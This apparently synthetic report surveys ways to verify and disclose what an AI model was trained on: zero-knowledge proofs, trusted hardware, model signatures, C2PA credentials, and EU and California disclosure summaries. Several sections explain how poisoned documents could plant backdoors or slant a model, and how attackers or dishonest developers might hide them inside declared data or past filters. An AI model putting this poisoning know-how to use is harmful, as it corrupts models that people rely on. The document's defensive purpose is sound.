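A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training, which show that a trainer correctly trained a model on a committed dataset without revealing the model or the dataset. A commitment is a short fingerprint of the dataset that stops the trainer from changing the data afterwards.

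To build such a proof, the trainer writes every operation in a training step as equations, then shows that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such sums without adding up the terms itself. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the trainer's reply halves the number of terms left to check. Thirty rounds are enough for about a billion terms, and the verifier would almost certainly detect a false total.

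Unlike a spot check, this kind of proof covers every operation in a training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a system in which the proof fails, except with negligible probability, if even one example is swapped for one that the declared policy does not allow.

Producing the proof is very slow, partly because it must cover every intermediate number. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software must process the model one layer at a time. Proving is also slow because it uses exact arithmetic on very large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic on small numbers.

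The results for the largest models are for low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). Xia and colleagues list a system called VeriLoRA that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days to prove on one processor. A company could do that for an important model, and Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning sets most of a model's values. But the proof would not show what data the base model was trained on.

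Proofs that cover all of a model's weights have only worked at a much smaller scale. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes per training step on VGG-11, an image-recognition network. The paper's own "proof of training" avoids these long proving times by having the trainer prove how a finished model scores on test texts, rather than how it was trained. The trainer commits to the model, and the auditor chooses the texts. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds. This could let an auditor test a secret model for a known bias, but it does not show which data produced the model.

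*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for much larger runs. It argues that existing proofs verify a different calculation from the one the processors performed, because they convert the model to exact arithmetic. In the proposed design, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of the dataset, starting weights and model design before training, and further roots for selected calculations during training. A device that the auditor installs on the network hashes the traffic between machines, so the trainer can't invent calculations that never took place. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the trainer proves that they match these records.

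The system's designers estimate that it would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. They cite an estimate that existing methods would cost about 500,000 times as much as training itself. Nobody has built the system, so its cost is a projection from measurements of individual parts. One part, making repeated runs on the same hardware match exactly, slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include several of the largest open models.

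### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains how a developer could train a model inside one. The processor hashes the training code it has loaded, and the code hashes the data it reads and the weights it produces. The processor then signs a report containing these hashes with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Anyone with the published code, data and weights can check them against the report.

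Training a model inside a processor's protected area covers the whole run and is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. But Zingg and colleagues report that researchers have shown this to be practical only for small models and fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. Those limits may soon disappear, because recent NVIDIA graphics processors also have protected areas.

Users then have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer. They also have to trust that nobody can attack the protected area, for example by measuring a chip's timing or power use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious problem for international agreements, because a few companies own the designs. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years.

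| Approach | Largest model tested | Cost | Main trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests and retraining (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus retraining | The trainer trusts the verifier with its secrets |
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | Slower training, plus repeating each step checked | Honest auditors cover enough of the steps |
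| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more training time | Nobody can break the attestor |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of low-rank fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the training step | The cryptography is sound |
| Trusted hardware (Zingg and colleagues) | Small models and fine-tuning | Much lower than zero-knowledge proofs | The chip manufacturer |

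None of these methods has been demonstrated on a model as large as the leading commercial ones. A developer could combine them, for example by using spot checks in pretraining and a full proof for a short fine-tuning run, but would still need another method for reinforcement learning.

### Poison inside the declared data

Even if one of these protocols worked perfectly on a frontier model, the government-funded article about elections would pass, because the developer declared it. A trainer who knew that auditors would check for undeclared documents could put the manipulated text in the declared ones.

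A complete inventory of a model's training data would at least let others search it for poison. If investigators exposed a propaganda network years later, the inventory would show which models had trained on its pages. But a zero-knowledge proof hides the data, including any poison, from everyone except the trainer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a partial solution called ZkAudit. The trainer commits to its data and weights, and auditors can later request the result of any calculation on them. An auditor could use this to count the pages from Clock Tower X's ten websites without seeing the rest of the corpus, but would first have to know about those sites.

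Zingg and colleagues examined what people gain when a developer releases a model's weights, data and code, as the Olmo developers do. Users can confirm they have the same files as everyone else, search the data for test questions that would inflate the model's scores, and repeat parts of the training as an approximate check. They can also read the data-loading code, which could reveal that someone had manipulated which documents the model saw or in what order.

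Users of a large open model still cannot confirm that the published data produced the published weights. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that exactly replaying training has worked for a model with about 1 billion parameters, but consider it too expensive for frontier models. The dataset is also too large to inspect closely. Even if someone found a backdoor, they would struggle to prove that the developer planted it, because an outsider could have poisoned a web page before the developer collected it.

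Openness can also help outside attackers, because someone who knows exactly how a developer filters web pages can write text that passes the filters. The developer has to weigh this risk against the chance that a member of the public will notice something its staff missed.

Zingg and colleagues suggest limiting a dishonest developer's control over the declared data by selecting it at random. The developer would publish a hash of a large pool of documents, and random numbers from a public source would then determine which documents to use and in what order. If half the pool were selected, a developer who needed 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to plant about 500, which might make them easier to find. Nobody has tested how well this method works or how much it would harm a model's performance. The method would do little against a propaganda campaign that had already spread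 across the web, because a random sample would contain about the same proportion of slanted articles as the pool.

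## What developers, standards and laws record about training data today

Nobody has yet demonstrated a proof of training data on a leading commercial model. For now, customers and regulators have to rely on simpler records: signatures on files, lists of components, and summaries that the law requires developers to write.

### Signed models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a project for signing AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its first full version. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software hashes each of a model's files and lists the hash beside the file's path in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, so users can check whether the weights have changed since.

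The key determines how much the signature shows about the model's origin. OpenSSF accepts Sigstore identities, ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate in any name, so such a certificate is evidence of origin only for users who already know that the key belongs to the developer.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This should get many more models signed, but the site would presumably also sign a model uploaded by an attacker using an author's account.

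No one seems to have published a count of how many users check these signatures. Ryan's tests of package managers are discouraging, since only one of the 25 tools verified signatures by default.

A model signature covers the finished weights, not the data used to train them. If 250 planted documents gave a model a backdoor during pretraining, the developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored weights, and every signature check would pass.

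### Bills of materials and C2PA credentials

A bill of materials for a model can list the datasets and other models that went into it. RAND lists one such format, CycloneDX's Machine Learning Bill of Materials, as a ready-made tool for tracking data. SPDX is another common format for software. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that SPDX 2.3 files carry no signature, so an attacker who replaces a component can also change its recorded hash.

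C2PA is a standard for attaching signed records, called Content Credentials, to photographs and videos. Its guidance also applies them to datasets and models. A dataset stored in one file gets one credential containing the file's hash. For a dataset in many files, a top-level credential lists the hash of each. The developer can name the dataset as an "ingredient" in the model's credential. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data, and each checkpoint's credential can list the previous checkpoint and the data used since. A user could follow these links from a finished model back to its first dataset.

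This format would suit a complete inventory, but the developer writes the list of ingredients. A valid credential shows only that the developer signed the list, so the developer could have trained on unlisted data or left out some of the listed datasets.

Scale is another problem. A list with one 32-byte hash for each of the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 124 gigabytes. A developer would more likely hash large files that each contain many documents, and then nobody could check a single document without having the whole file.

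C2PA recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset, because an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data is divided or ordered. It also suggests that statistical analysis of the parts could prove that nobody had cherry-picked them. Such analysis could not prove this, because if slanted articles entered the corpus before the developer divided it, every part would contain about the same proportion of them and the parts would match.

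### Dataset fingerprints

Trail of Bits' *Datasig* presents a tool for comparing datasets without sharing them. It measures the overlap between datasets A and B as the number of items in both divided by the number in either:

similarity = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Comparing every item would require access to both datasets, so Datasig uses a technique called MinHash. It hashes every item, then in effect shuffles all possible hashes 400 times and records which of the dataset's items comes first each time. The chance that two datasets have the same first item equals their similarity, so the share of matches among the 400 estimates that similarity. The security company gives an error of about 5 per cent. In one test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it compared the training set with half of itself and got a similarity of 52.5 per cent instead of 50.

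A fingerprint this short would almost never reveal a small attack. Suppose somebody adds 250 documents to a corpus of 260 million. The fingerprint changes only if a planted document comes first in one of the 400 shuffles, which has a probability of about:

400 × 250 ÷ 260,000,250 ≈ 0.04 per cent

A Merkle root would certainly differ between the two versions, but it could not show how similar they were. Datasig is better suited to checking whether two developers bought the same labels from a vendor, since they could compare fingerprints without revealing the labels. But it counts only identical items, so two corpora made from the same web pages with different text extractors might appear almost unrelated.

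### The European Union's public summary

Government advice on these tools is voluntary. The joint information sheet *AI Data Security*, for example, recommends signatures and provenance tracking. The European Union and California instead require developers to publish written descriptions of their data.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage from pretraining to alignment, but not pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering.

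| Type of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages it crawled itself | The crawler's name and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
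| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | The names of any models on the market that generated it, and information about other models |
| Human labels and other sources | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. A developer that used ten trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed. That is about 700,000 times the size of the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with pretraining corpora, so a developer could usually leave them unnamed too, although Bhatia and colleagues found that a model gets most of its values from fine-tuning.

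The list of domains is more promising. Most websites are small, so the Hanover Institute's site, with 560,000 words, might well reach the top 10 per cent of a developer's own crawl. But the list does not include pages from ready-made public datasets, so a developer that got the institute's reports through Common Crawl would only have to name Common Crawl. The list also omits subdomains, so the Slovak content farm that Šuppa and colleagues found would appear under the name of its hosting service. It is also unclear whether developers should rank domains by file size, tokens or some other measure, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

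Preference data gets very little attention. In a January 2025 draft, the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, proposed that developers identify private third-party datasets that made up more than 5 per cent of that category. The final form dropped this. Developers do have to disclose models that supplied feedback for reinforcement learning, which is useful because a model acting as a judge can pass on a trait without writing any training text. They don't have to disclose the judge's system prompt, where the trait was easiest to see in most subliminal learning experiments.

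The form also covers how developers remove illegal content, but not their "data selection practices". In Liu and colleagues' experiments, data selection alone determined whose views a model expressed.

### Who checks the summaries

The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and can demand changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission rules out checking whether a developer used specific content. This is understandable, since the Commission's notice presents the summary mainly as a way to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. But the limit means nobody has the job of confirming that the summary is complete.

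The duty to publish the public summary began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 for older ones. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that recent amendments postponed other parts of the law but not this one. The AI Office can now also demand internal documents and access to models for evaluation, which could be more useful than the summary if the Office suspected that someone had manipulated a model.

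Few developers complied in the first few months. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

They then scored the five documents against up to 242 criteria. The document for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, did best, with 93 per cent for transparency. Phi-4's document scored 33 per cent. Where the form called for details of public data, it contained a statement that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

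A summary can score well without giving readers much information about the data. Bria, an image company, got full marks for transparency in every section on data sources. It trains only on licensed data, about which the form requires almost no information. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 also scored well, although its summary did not describe the training data of the earlier model that SmolLM3 was built on.

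### How OpenAI filled in the form

OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, four days before enforcement began. In September it published the seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a newer model. The company reports training that model on more than ten trillion tokens of text, the highest of the form's three ranges. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl.

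In the field for the top 10 per cent of domains, OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but names no domains. It says that it obtained private data from third parties covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It also says that it and its vendors created data with experienced professionals, but it does not name the vendors.

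OpenAI's answers on synthetic data are more specific. The company lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources, so a trait in any of them might have passed to GPT-6 Astra. It also used "specialized internal and third-party models" that it does not name, and an investigator tracing an unexpected trait would need to know which ones.

OpenAI's crawl ended in about May 2026, and OpenAI gives 6 August as the latest date for any of the data. The Hanover Institute published its reports between 6 and 14 August, so they can have had almost no influence on the original GPT-6 Astra. They could have influenced later versions, which OpenAI covers with the same summary but which may have newer data. The ten Clock Tower X sites are possible sources even for the original, because Common Crawl captured them between January and June and OpenAI does not specify which Common Crawl archives it used.

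In its summary, OpenAI describes filtering for quality, safety, personal information, copyright infringement and illegal content. The summary contains nothing about planted text or tampering by employees, and the form has no field for either.

Other developers' descriptions are similarly broad. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* lists pages from the company's own crawler, third-party datasets, and user conversations that were submitted as feedback, shared by opt-in or flagged for breaking its rules. Outsiders can see from this list which routes an attacker could use, such as submitting feedback or publishing web pages, but not how much each route contributed to the training data.

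### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of training data covering 12 topics (*Civil Code section 3111*). Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough) and the dates of collection. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data, whether they used synthetic data, and whether and why they cleaned or modified the datasets. The law applies to anyone who releases a generative AI system to Californians, with exceptions such as systems built for national defence and available only to a federal entity.

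OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. It lists the sources as public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It describes the processing as "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that Anthropic's early filing also gave only general descriptions.

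The two laws at least let readers compare a company's answers. OpenAI said in its California disclosure that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in its EU summary it dates its crawled data from March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may be when the pages first appeared online or in an archive. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document.

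The statute does not assign anyone to check the summaries and sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI has sued to block the statute, AB 2013. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law temporarily, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, so developers still have to comply.

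### What open projects publish

Developers of fully open models release the data itself. Anyone can download Olmo 3's corpus, weights and code, and count the pages from a suspicious website without asking the developer. Researchers have already found suspicious material in open data, including the Slovak content farm in FineWeb2 and the Nepenthes page in FineWeb. They could not have found either from a summary that named only Common Crawl.

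The table compares what each kind of record can show about the four claims.

| Record | Integrity | Origin | Completeness | Benign content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF signature on a model | Yes, for the weights only | Who signed the weights | No | No |
| Bill of materials | Only if it is signed and includes hashes | The sources the developer lists | Developer's word | No |
| C2PA credential for a dataset | Yes | Who signed the dataset | Developer's word | No |
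| Datasig fingerprint | Large changes only | No | No | No |
| EU public summary | No | Large public datasets and main domains | Developer's word, with small sources unnamed | No |
| California summary | No | General description of sources | Developer's word, in outline only | No |
| Fully open release | Yes | Outsiders can trace many pages | Outsiders can repeat some training steps | Outsiders can search for signs of manipulation |

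### Arguments for and against disclosure

The case for disclosure is that developers will not find every problem themselves. California argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems and work out where a bias might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), about a brief supporting the state, argues that large technology companies have a monopoly on what the public knows about these systems and that transparency laws can break it. The current summaries are too vague to achieve much of this. For example, a user who noticed that a chatbot favoured one government's policies could not use OpenAI's California disclosure to identify any website to investigate.

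Developers reply that the details are valuable. According to Popular AI, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. CAIDP, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own trade secrets. xAI's argument is stronger for data that a developer paid experts to write than for public web pages, which every competitor can crawl.

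Copyright gives developers another reason to be vague about their training data. The EU summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their claims, so each domain a developer names could lead to a lawsuit. A developer might therefore withhold a list of domains that would also help investigators find propaganda.

The third objection is that disclosure helps attackers, and the evidence for this is mixed. The spreadsheet of approved sites that Tom's Guide described would have shown an attacker where to publish. An attacker who knew how much FineWeb's filters depend on punctuation would also make sure to include it. But feedback from Olmo 3's filters did little to help Graf and colleagues' planted comments, probably because those filters score whole pages. Keeping filters secret therefore matters more against attackers who run their own websites than against those who post comments.

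A developer could answer specific questions about its training data without publishing all of it. The European Commission already recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they trained on content from a particular domain. This is voluntary and meant mainly for copyright claims, but investigators could use the same process to ask whether a developer trained on the ten Clock Tower X sites.

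Investigators would still need a way to check the answer. The developer could list the domains it used in alphabetical order, build a Merkle tree from the list and publish the root before training. To show that a domain was absent, it would reveal the two neighbouring entries that the domain would have fallen between. The developer could not then change the list after a scandal, provided somebody had checked that the list was in order. Showing that the model had learned only from those domains would require a proof of training data.
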